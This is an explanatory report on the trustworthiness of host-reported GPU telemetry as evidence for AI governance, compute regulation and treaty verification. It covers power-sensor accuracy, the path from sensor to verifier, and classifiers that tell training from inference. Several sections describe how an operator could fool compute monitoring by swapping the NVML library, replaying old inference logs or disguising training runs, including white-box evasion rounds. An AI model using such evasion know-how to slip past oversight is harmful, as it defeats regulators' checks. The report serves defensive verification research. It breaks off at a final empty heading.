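# Trustworthiness of Host-Reported GPU Telemetry as Governance Evidence

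## What is GPU telemetry, and why would a regulator want it?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but companies now use data-centre versions, most of them from the American firm NVIDIA, to build and run AI models. A GPU sits in a server, called the host, whose main processor loads programs and data onto it. The host's operating system communicates with the GPU through a driver, software that NVIDIA supplies and the server's administrator installs.

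GPU telemetry consists of readings from sensors and counters on the GPU board, which track power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Software on the host can read them at any time. Data-centre staff use telemetry to spot overheating cards and idle chips. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that it might also help to check whether a company or state is following rules on AI, because it gives an outsider clues about what kind of job a chip is doing without exposing the code or data. The weakness is that the readings reach the outsider through the host, which often belongs to the party under scrutiny.

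Most monitoring tools get their figures from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a set of functions that any program on the host can call. The best-known tool is nvidia-smi, a command-line program that prints the readings or logs them to a file at a chosen interval. For fleets of servers, NVIDIA offers the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring service that adds finer measurements, such as how busy the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits are. These tools can also change how the chip behaves. According to NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual, capping a GPU's power or locking its clock speed requires root (full administrator rights on the host).

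### The nine readings

Nine NVML readings are the most useful for working out what a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled them once a second and trained a classifier on them that distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, provided the readings were genuine. The definitions below follow NVIDIA's manual.

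| Reading | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | % | Share of the last sample period (a sixth of a second to one second, depending on the product) in which at least one program was running on the GPU |
| Memory utilisation | % | Share of the same period in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | MB | How much of the GPU's on-board memory is occupied |
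| Power draw | W | Electricity that the whole board consumes, either at the latest measurement or as an average over the last second |
| Temperature | °C | Heat of the GPU's core |
| SM clock | MHz | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculating |
| Memory clock | MHz | Speed of the GPU's memory |
| PCIe transmit | MB/s | Data leaving the GPU over PCIe, the usual connection between GPU and host |
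| PCIe receive | MB/s | Data arriving at the GPU over the same connection |

Some of these readings measure less than their names suggest. GPU utilisation of 100% means only that some program was running throughout the sample period, so a small program can produce that figure while using only a small part of the chip. Where the host's operating system manages the GPU's memory, NVIDIA warns that the memory-used figure depends on the operating system's own bookkeeping, which may still count memory that a finished program left behind. On machines that connect the GPU and host by a link faster than PCIe, the PCIe figures may miss most of the traffic between them. None of the nine readings counts arithmetic operations, which lawmakers have tended to use for their thresholds.

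The nine readings are easy to collect and reveal little. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them, and reading them does not noticeably slow the chip. Profilers, the tools programmers use to examine their code in detail, record far more but can slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time of one profiler-based monitoring scheme at 1,200% to 5,300%, which would stretch a one-hour job to between 13 and 54 hours. The nine readings also contain no model weights, training data or source code, which makes them easier for a regulator to request than almost anything else it might want to see.

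### Training, inference and the rules

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, which are set by training. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples, computes its predictions (the forward pass), measures the error, works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights. A large training run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times, on hundreds or thousands of chips, over weeks or months. Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it needs only the forward pass and doesn't change the weights.

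The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as the physical fact that a cheater cannot avoid. But the ratio holds per unit of text. A busy inference server can draw as much power as a training server by processing more text, so a classifier has to use patterns over time and across several readings as well as wattage.

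Rules tend to target training because it creates dangerous capabilities and is hard to do on a small scale. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that once a model is trained, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, whereas training leaves a large physical footprint. He lists several kinds of rule that a government could enforce by monitoring training: mandatory reporting of large runs, bans or approval requirements for the riskiest ones, and mandatory safety changes to the resulting models. Inspecting a building does not help much with enforcing these rules, since the same racks can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Some proposals for an international agreement would restrict training above a certain size but not inference, so enforcing them requires a way to tell the two apart on the same chip.

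The United States had a rule of the first kind for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which took effect in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about any training run that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second (about the peak rate of NVIDIA's H100 at 16-bit precision), would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The government relied on developers to report their own runs. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

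No federal statute has taken its place. Three frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The existing laws are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties do not depend on GPU readings. In California, developers mostly write the disclosures themselves (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

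The federal government now regulates access to computing power directly through export controls. On 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, came into force. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's rated speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit.

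The criteria in this rule differ from those in the 2023 order. They are the capacity that a data centre makes available and the nationality of the customer, whether the chips are used for training or inference. The rule also covers later transfers, including a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one, so a single check at the time of sale cannot establish whether a data centre complies. Regulators therefore need continuing information about chips after they have left the seller, and telemetry is the most obvious source.

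### Who would rely on the readings

A verifier is anyone who has to judge a claim about a GPU from outside. Cloud providers, which rent GPUs to customers, are the verifiers closest to the hardware. Some governance proposals would have them record what customers do and enforce limits on it. A customer might split one training run across several providers to stay under a reporting threshold, a tactic known as compute structuring. To catch this, each provider must first recognise training on its own machines.

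The vendor is another candidate. NVIDIA has a legal and commercial interest in where its chips end up. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Regulators have stronger powers than either, since they can fine or prosecute. Shavit compares the records they might demand to those that banks keep of financial transactions. He proposes that firmware, the low-level code on the chip, occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, so that inspectors can later match these snapshots against the developer's record of its training runs. The snapshots would reveal much more about the model than a power reading could, but they require new firmware and a developer who keeps full records,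 whereas NVML readings are already available on today's chips.

Treaty partners have the hardest task, because the other side is a state with its own engineers and intelligence services. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) require verification to work even against states determined to hide a violation. They identify six possible layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes, and judge that a cheating state could probably get around the technical layers until research on them advances substantially.

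For all four, the value of a reading depends on who controls the host. A tenant, meaning a customer who rents GPU time, controls only their own programs, while the cloud provider controls the operating system, the driver and NVML. A tenant who wants to disguise a training run therefore has to change the run itself, for example by slowing it down, padding it with idle time or mixing it with inference. This uses up computing time, and the readings still accurately describe the altered job.

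The operator is whoever owns or runs the hardware and controls the host. An operator can do everything a tenant can, and can also replace the software that passes the readings on. The chip can then train at full speed while the host reports something else. Rahman and Tajdari test their classifier with both tenants and operators in mind, but for operators they have to assume hardware that prevents tampering with the readings.

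A party's title in a contract does not always show whether it is an operator or a verifier. A customer who rents an entire physical server with administrator rights controls the host, so it counts as an operator for most purposes. A cloud provider is both. It is a verifier of its tenants, whose activity it can observe well, but to a regulator it is an operator whose claims need checking, including those about its tenants.

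Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption helps set the standard of proof, because a verifier facing such a party needs a high enough chance of detecting forgery but does not need to make it impossible.

### What a reading needs to count as evidence

Suppose an operator gives a regulator a log file as proof that its chips were only serving a finished model. One of the file's millions of lines records that a GPU with a certain serial number drew 310 watts at 14:00 on 3 March. Six conditions must hold before the regulator should accept the log as proof.

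The line must be authentic, meaning that the reading came from the chip it names. NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique identifier, and nvidia-smi prints it beside the readings, but the printed identifier is only text, so anyone can put it next to any figure. The line must also have integrity, meaning that nobody altered the 310 on its way from the sensor to the regulator.

Freshness means that a reading describes the moment it is supposed to describe. An operator could record a week of inference and submit those readings again after a week of training, with every wattage exactly as the chip first reported it. The timestamp in nvidia-smi's output does little to prevent this, because it is the host's system time and the operator sets the host's clock.

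A complete log leaves nothing out. Every reading in a log can be accurate even if the log omits the nights, or 100 of the 1,000 chips. Baker and colleagues build their framework around this difference. They separate checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses, which includes looking for data centres that nobody has mentioned. Telemetry alone cannot rule out undeclared uses, because a hidden chip sends no readings. Shavit proposes tracking chips through the supply chain so that owners cannot understate how many they have. Gaps in the record of a known chip are easier to handle. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspection regimes can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI agreement could treat missing hours in the same way.

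Accuracy is how closely a reported figure matches the physical quantity it measures. A sensor can be wrong without anyone cheating, and reporting its reading faithfully does not correct the error.

The last property is relevance, meaning that the reading has to support the particular claim it is used for. A wattage may help show whether a chip was training, but not where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, which is what the November export rule depends on. The nine readings also don't add up to a count of operations, so a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to estimate the total from the type of chip, the hours it ran and an assumed efficiency.

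A cloud provider monitoring its tenants can establish the first four properties with little extra effort, at least for its own chips, because it collects the readings on machines it controls. It still has to check whether the sensors are accurate and whether the classifier interprets the patterns correctly. A regulator or treaty partner who receives the same file from an operator initially has reason to doubt all six properties.

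## How does a reading get from the chip to the verifier, and how accurate is it?

The operator's log shows a reading of 310 watts at 14:00 on 3 March. Before it reached the regulator, that reading passed through a circuit on the GPU board, firmware on the chip, a driver, a library and a logging program on the host, and a network. Different parties wrote the code for these stages, and the operator can change most of it.

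### From the sensor to the database

To measure a GPU's power, a monitoring chip reads the voltage across shunt resistors, small components with a very low, known resistance that carry current to the GPU. The voltage gives the current and hence the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found these components. On an RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card, the resistors are on the front of the board, and the monitoring chip and a small microcontroller are on the back. Some older and cheaper cards lack this circuit and estimate their power from how busy parts of the chip are. The measurement is unsigned at this stage, and anyone who can reach the board can alter the circuit.

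The next stage is firmware. NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small extra processor that handles start-up and management. According to NVIDIA's description in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, one part of the driver runs on the host and another on the GSP. NVIDIA releases the GSP part only as binary files, so outsiders cannot read its source code. The host loads the file onto the GPU, and the chip rejects altered copies because NVIDIA signs the file, but the signature does not cover the readings that the firmware sends out.

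The host's part is the kernel driver, which runs inside the operating system. It exchanges messages with the GSP through a command queue and a status queue, as the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* page describes. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver's kernel modules with every release. The older closed version still exists for some chips, but GPUs of the Blackwell generation (2024) and later work only with the open-source modules. The driver's README explains how to build the modules from source and install them in place of NVIDIA's prebuilt copies.

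The published driver source lets anyone inspect what an unmodified driver does with a power reading. But an operator can edit that code, and a verifier can't tell from the published source which version a particular host is running. Linux can refuse to load kernel modules that lack a trusted signature, but the machine's owner can add their own key to the trusted list.

NVML sits above the driver and remains closed source. When NVIDIA first opened its kernel modules, it kept the same firmware and user-mode software (the programs and libraries that run outside the operating system's core), and it requires all of these parts to come from the same release. NVML is a library file on the host's disk, so an administrator can replace it without seeing its source, or put another program between it and whatever calls it. The values it returns are plain numbers without a signature.

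A program called an agent then collects the readings and sends them on. It may be DCGM, a cloud provider's own tool or a short script. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes an agent on a university cluster that queries DCGM on each host every 100 milliseconds, holds 600 samples in memory, then writes them to a database. A reading can therefore spend up to a minute in the host's memory, and the database file belongs to that host too. A remote verifier would need another program to copy the data out.

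Encryption can protect the copy as it crosses the network. An agent could also sign each batch, but the key would be stored on the host, so the signature would prove only that the batch came from someone with access to that host. Because the verifier controls its own database, it can be sure that nobody altered the 310 reading after it arrived.

| Stage | Who supplies it | Who can change it | What carries a signature |
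|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor circuit | NVIDIA or the board's manufacturer | Anyone with physical access | Nothing |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA, as closed binaries | NVIDIA; the operator chooses which release to install | The program, not the readings |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA, with published source | The host's administrator | The module, possibly with the operator's own key |
| NVML | NVIDIA, as a closed library | The host's administrator | Not the readings |
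| Agent | NVIDIA, the operator or a third party | The host's administrator | Batches of readings, if its author adds this |
| Network and database | The verifier or its contractor | Whoever runs them | The connection, if encrypted |

### The route through the management controller

Data-centre servers usually contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own firmware and network connection and keeps working when the main operating system is down, so staff can restart a crashed machine remotely. A reading sent through the BMC, a route called "out-of-band", bypasses the host's operating system, the kernel driver and NVML.

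Staff log in to the controller with a username and password and read the figures through Redfish, an industry-standard web interface. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* page, which documents the interface for one of the company's power-management tools, lists each GPU's average power for DGX H100 and H200 servers, and current power, total energy used and temperature for the newer B200. It lists no per-GPU utilisation, memory use, clock speeds or PCIe traffic, so a classifier that needs all nine NVML readings could not run on the metrics it does list.

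Part of the code for this route is public. In May 2025, NVIDIA engineers added support for GPU power and energy readings to OpenBMC (2025), an open-source project that produces firmware for management controllers. Their code fetches the figures from the GPU itself. One of their test replies, from a GB200 server, gives a power draw of 27.181 watts along with the sensor's name, range and health status, but no signature or timestamp. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* page lists two more detailed documents, the out-of-band specification for its eight-GPU Hopper boards and its telemetry catalogue, only by their document numbers on a partner portal.

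This route is outside the control of someone who controls only the operating system. For example, if a cloud provider rents out an entire server with administrator rights, the customer can replace the driver and NVML, but the provider can still read the GPU's power through the controller. This works only if the provider keeps the controller's password and closes the local connection through which many servers let a host administrator create controller accounts.

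A regulator checking the provider gains much less. The operator owns the controller, holds its password and decides who can reach it over the network. The operator can also update the controller's firmware, which may come from the server's maker, a specialist such as AMI or the OpenBMC project. The same password allows GPU firmware updates. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* page shows a single command that updates the GPU components of a DGX B200 through the controller. The controller could provide better evidence if another party held its keys, but on a normal server the operator controls it.

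A second route still makes forgery harder, since a forger has to keep two sets of figures consistent. But the two can also disagree without any forgery. HPE has warned customers that the controller on its ProLiant Compute XD685 servers did not report GPU temperatures correctly, and advised them to use DCGM instead. Both routes also start at the same GPU, so an error in the sensor affects both.

### How accurate is the power reading?

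Even if nobody has altered the log, the 310-watt figure can be wrong, either because the sensor measures power inaccurately or because the figure covers a different period than the reader assumes.

Yang and colleagues carried out the broadest published test of both problems. They examined more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs of over 25 models, from twelve chip generations up to the H100. On the 20 or so cards they could physically reach, they placed a meter between the power supply and the GPU and recorded the meter's readings 5,000 times a second. They wrote a test program that switches the GPU between high and low power at precisely controlled intervals, and compared the meter's readings with nvidia-smi's.

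NVIDIA's documentation at the time gave the accuracy as within 5 watts, though the power definitions in its May 2026 manual no longer give a margin. Yang and colleagues found instead that the error grows in proportion to the power, and for most cards stays within about 5%. On a 700-watt H100 that would be up to 35 watts. The likely cause is the shunt resistors, whose real resistance differs slightly from its nominal value. Each card has its own fixed error, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, and the relation between reported and true power on a single card is almost perfectly linear. So a verifier can trust a change in one card's readings more than a difference between two cards. Testing each card once against a meter would remove most of the error, but few data centres would want to do that for ten thousand chips.

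Timing is a bigger problem. Users can query nvidia-smi as often as they like, but its power reading updates only every 20 or 100 milliseconds, and each reading is an average over a window that may be shorter or longer than that interval. Yang and colleagues found the window's length by averaging the known load over windows of different lengths and keeping the one that best reproduced nvidia-smi's output. The method needs no meter, so they could also use it on rented cloud GPUs. The table gives their results for drivers later than version 530, released in 2023.

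| GPU | New figure every | Each figure averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere cards and Ada generation, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 25 ms |

The best-known finding from this work is that the A100 and H100 measure power for only 25% of the running time. On the H100, this applies to the "instant" setting, while the default averages power over the whole of the last second. The A100 still has no one-second average, according to NVIDIA's 2026 manual. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program repeatedly on an A100, nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which parts of the program fell inside the measurement window.

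They found a different problem when they tested the GH200, which combines a GPU and a main processor in one package. The "instant" figure covered both processors and probably the memory too, although its label suggested the GPU alone. The GPU's measurement window was 20 milliseconds in every 100.

Yang and colleagues measured the energy use of nine real programs, including image recognition and language processing. When they ran each program once and used nvidia-smi's figures uncorrected, the error averaged 39% and reached 70%. It fell to about 5% when they repeated each program for at least five seconds, added short delays to shift its phase and discarded the first readings. A training run that lasts for weeks already provides the repetition, but errors can still be large if the workload repeats in time with the sampling. On the A100, a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds gave errors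 with a standard deviation of up to 30% until they added the delays.

Polling less often widens the gaps between measurements. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes one reading a second, so on an A100 its power readings cover 25 milliseconds of each second, or 2.5% of the time. The classifier still made no errors on undisguised A100 jobs, which suggests that sparse sampling harms energy estimates more than judgements about the type of work.

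Newer chips offer a better way to measure total energy, a counter in NVML that adds up consumption continuously. The difference between two readings gives the energy used in between, however far apart they are. A regulator who read the counter once an hour would get the total but miss the pattern of the work. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on the counter because one-second averages blur short bursts of inference. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found that many workstation and consumer cards lack the counter, and that some Blackwell server cards had it even though nvidia-smi's list of fields indicated otherwise. That study's software records which method produced each energy figure and never treats a zero as a measurement. A log meant as evidence would benefit from the same rules, since a counter reading and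 an estimate from sampled power look identical in a file.

AMD's MI300A has a similar limit. Its firmware smooths the average power reading so heavily that a jump from idle to full power takes a few seconds to show up completely, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026).

### The smart-plug check

Few people can put a meter between a GPU and its power supply, so a cheaper test measures the whole computer's power at the wall. The GPU's share is then hard to isolate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) subtracts CPU and memory power from the total, then subtracts the extra power that the computer draws only when busy and that none of its sensors report.

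Rahman and Tajdari made such a test with a TP-Link smart plug on one desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a gaming card. They ran 49 workloads and collected 13,571 pairs of readings, one from the plug and one from NVML, typically less than a tenth of a second apart. Thirteen of the workloads were ordinary, and the other 36 were training jobs in disguise. For the ordinary ones, the best-fitting line was:

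wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

The rest of the computer draws the 76 watts. The slope of 0.97 means that when NVML showed the GPU drawing 100 watts more, the plug showed about 97 more, which is good agreement for such a cheap device. The comparison is a weaker test of the sensor. Readings typically fell 38 watts from the line, so the plug could not confirm the figure for any single second. A power supply also wastes some electricity as heat, which should push the slope above 1, so the near-match may partly come from errors that cancel out.

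The slope rose to 1.50 when the disguised jobs were included. Some disguises worked the main processor hard, and for these jobs wall power exceeded NVML power by 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. NVML measures only the GPU, so it was not wrong in these cases, but the plug picked up signs of evasion that the GPU's own readings could not show, at least on a desktop with a single GPU.

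### Utilisation, clocks and traffic

NVML's GPU utilisation figure measures the share of time the GPU is running work, not how much of the chip is in use. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* ran an endless loop on different numbers of streaming multiprocessors and found that this figure could greatly exceed the share of multiprocessors in use, which DCGM reports separately. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip can also show high utilisation while it waits for memory or for other chips.

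NVIDIA has added better counters, called GPM, to NVML for the H100 and later chips. They accumulate continuously, so no burst of activity falls between samples. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, RWTH Aachen University, 2026) compared them with the older counters on 208 H100s over four weeks. The correlation with power draw was 0.79 for the old utilisation figure, 0.86 for GPM's version of it, and 0.95 for GPM's measure of how many multiprocessors were busy.

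Wassermann and colleagues then checked two of the new metrics against Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler, using a chemistry program and two standard benchmark suites. The raw figures differed from the profiler's by an average of 28.35 percentage points for multiprocessor utilisation and 8.74 for occupancy, which measures how full the multiprocessors are. Much of the gap came from differing definitions. The GPM metrics count clock cycles, including those when no program is running, and the clock speed varies, while the profiler covers only the time when a program is running. They estimated the clock speed during that time and rescaled the figures, which in their worked example turned a raw 30% into 44%. After this correction, the average differences fell to 2.31 and 0.95 points. A verifier who received the raw numbers without the clock readings could not make the correction.

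Clock speed readings are noisy because NVML reports the speed at a single instant. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the clock of an H100 sampled a thousand times a second ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz during one steady calculation. The noise averages out over several minutes. In a 50-minute test on a newer chip, sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second changed an efficiency estimate of about 55% by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

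The PCIe figures leave the largest gaps. According to NVIDIA's manual, each one covers only the last 20 milliseconds, so one reading a second covers 2% of the time. GPM's PCIe counters avoid this, but Wassermann and colleagues found that nvidia-smi prints them one sampling interval late. In their test with a 90-second interval, a transfer appeared one line late in the log.

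## What do workload classifiers assume about the counters?

A workload classifier uses a series of GPU readings to work out what kind of job produced them. It looks for patterns, so a sensor that is always 5% too high has little effect on its results. Researchers have built and tested these classifiers on genuine readings, so the published accuracy figures don't apply to falsified ones.

### Job logs from supercomputers

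Computing centres did much of the early work because they wanted to use their machines more efficiently. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published logs from an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*. The cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, starts nvidia-smi when a job begins and stops it when the job ends. While the job runs, nvidia-smi writes the GPU's readings to the server's disk every 100 milliseconds.

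*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned part of this data into a public contest. The researchers ran and labelled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 kinds of neural network, and asked entrants to identify the network from about a minute of seven GPU readings. Their best attempt, a random forest (many decision trees that vote on the answer), was right 93.02% of the time, but only 81.80% on the first minute of each job, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) passed 95% by summarising the whole job instead of one minute. Every job in the contest was a training job, so these scores do not show whether a program can tell training from inference.

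Other centres have used similar logs to find waste. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, studied 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California. The administrators there sample the counters every ten seconds, and users cannot change the rate. Cankur and colleagues removed the very rare impossible values, such as utilisation above 100%, as probable counter errors. They also removed jobs from staff accounts, since these were often maintenance. Both steps make sense in a study of efficiency, but an inspector would want to look at exactly those records, because an impossible value may be a sign of tampering and staff have administrator rights. *Minos* (2026), a newer system for supercomputers, is also meant for management. It groups similar programs so that administrators can choose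 clock-speed limits for a new one without profiling it first.

Mistakes can enter such logs even when nobody is cheating. At Indiana University, a script runs at the end of each job and collects the usage records that NVML keeps for every program. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, reports that the same record sometimes appeared under two jobs, partly because the script read every GPU in the server, including those assigned to someone else, and partly because different servers reuse the same program ID numbers. The staff fixed the first problem by restricting the script to the job's own GPUs, and added start times and serial numbers to the records to track the second.

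None of these studies addressed spoofing. The users were mostly researchers with no reason to hide their work, and the administrators who collected the readings wanted them to be accurate. The MIT team hoped to catch misuse such as cryptocurrency mining and password cracking, but the suspects would be users, and the centre would still control the log.

### Five rounds against disguised training

In a study published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested how well classification works when somebody is trying to hide the training. They did 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, the program was written to look like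 something else.

They cut the once-a-second readings into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 figures for each, including averages, spreads, how fast memory filled up and how closely a reading repeated itself some seconds later. They tried four kinds of classifier on these figures. A random forest of 400 trees did best, narrowly ahead of another tree-based method, while the simplest, logistic regression, reached only 89.8%.

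The classifier Rahman and Tajdari propose for real use first decides whether a job is AI work and, if so, whether it is training. The second step ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so a cheater gains nothing by copying another chip's typical wattage. It relies on changes over time, which they found to be necessary. In a separate test on an H100, they measured the ratio of calculation to memory traffic, a common way to characterise a program, and 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range for training.

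The headline accuracy of 98.2% comes from five-fold cross-validation on the whole collection, with all the windows from one run kept in the same fold. The training data could still include other runs that used the same disguise, so the figure measures how well the classifier handles tactics that appear in its training data.

To test unfamiliar tactics, Rahman and Tajdari held back one family of disguises at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held back. The average over 18 families was 95.2%. Adding two families in which the attacker knew how the classifier worked lowers it to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, mix up the two tests and give 98.2% as the average for held-back strategies. The mistake is understandable, since Rahman and Tajdari's discussion mentions 98.2% and "leave-one-out adversarial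 robustness" in the same sentence.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari first designed new disguises against the current classifier, as a cheater would, and then retrained the classifier, as a monitor would. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier caught before and after retraining. The last column covers disguises that they left out of the retraining.

| Round | Class of disguise | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining, disguise unfamiliar |
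|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use, imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% (rounded) |
| 5 | Attacker knows the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier always detected a disguise once its training data included examples of it. New disguises often worked at first, so a regulator would have to keep looking for them and retraining the classifier.

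Training spread over several GPUs was the hardest to hide, which matters because large AI models need thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must be using the traffic's side effects on those readings, such as pauses in power draw. They tested only single servers, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters (weights), so applying the result to large clusters is an extrapolation.

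The classifier also stayed above 99% accuracy when tested on a GPU model excluded from its training data. But when trained on a single consumer card, it often scored under 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would need sample data from a range of hardware, though not from every model it might encounter.

### What the cheaters in the test could not do

In the experiment, the cheater could disguise a job only by changing the program that ran on the GPU. NVML reported the GPU's activity accurately, and the cheater could not falsify its readings.

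Rahman and Tajdari state this condition openly. They assume hardware that prevents an operator from switching off the polling, altering the values it returns, or feeding invented readings into the monitoring system. They repeat this assumption among the paper's limitations and list three hardware protections that a real system would need. On current servers, the condition fails for an operator but holds reasonably well for a tenant.

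Better training data cannot remove the need for this condition. A classifier works only from a table of numbers and has no information about the link between that record and the chip, so if an operator resubmits an old record of inference, the classifier will correctly label it as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no amount of classifier hardening can detect this kind of substitution.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, treating both the host and the GPU as possibly hostile. Instead of relying on the vendor's counters, it uses calculation times and the GPU's memory behavior to look for signs of activity. Rahman and Tajdari consider it complementary to their own work because it examines what a verifier can still learn when the counters are useless.

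### Does the cheater know the classifier?

In the fifth round, the attackers had full knowledge of the fourth-round classifier (white-box access), and their best attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of these attacks, the classifier caught 87.4% of disguised full fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 42.6% of a lighter kind that trains only a small add-on to the model, in each case without having trained on examples of that attack.

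Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and consider it equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

Gargiulo disagrees in a LessWrong post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*. He argues that states that distrust each other would not accept judgements from a program they could not inspect, so a treaty would have to give both sides the classifier, and an attacker would not need spies to get it. Gargiulo wants the algorithm to be public and the measurements to be taken at random, secret times.

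Whether to assume that an attacker has the classifier depends on who is checking whom. A cloud provider can keep its classifier private, and it would be unusual for a tenant to obtain a copy. Between states, Gargiulo has the better argument. Even a secret classifier might not stay secret for long. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post on verification, assumes that both sides have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. For a treaty, the 43–87% range is a better guide than 98.2%, but it rests on only eleven variants of two families of attack. Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to find out whether an attacker with full knowledge can always win.

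They also argue that disguise wastes too much computing time to be practical for the largest training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on an H200 and found that training ran 28% to 69% slower than undisguised full fine-tuning, so a job takes between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long. That is a serious delay for a company racing its competitors, but, as Gargiulo points out, an actor with other motives can wait.

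Forgery would make most of this dispute irrelevant. An operator who can submit false readings does not need to study the classifier or slow down training, because a recording of ordinary inference will pass. In a footnote, Rahman and Tajdari describe an "absolute worst-case scenario" in which the developer corrupts the regulator's classifier and compromises the monitored hardware. Calling this the worst case makes sense if the readings are secure. On a current server, however, an operator can get the same result by replacing a library file on its own disk, which is much easier than infiltrating a regulator.

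### What a report is worth when forgery is possible

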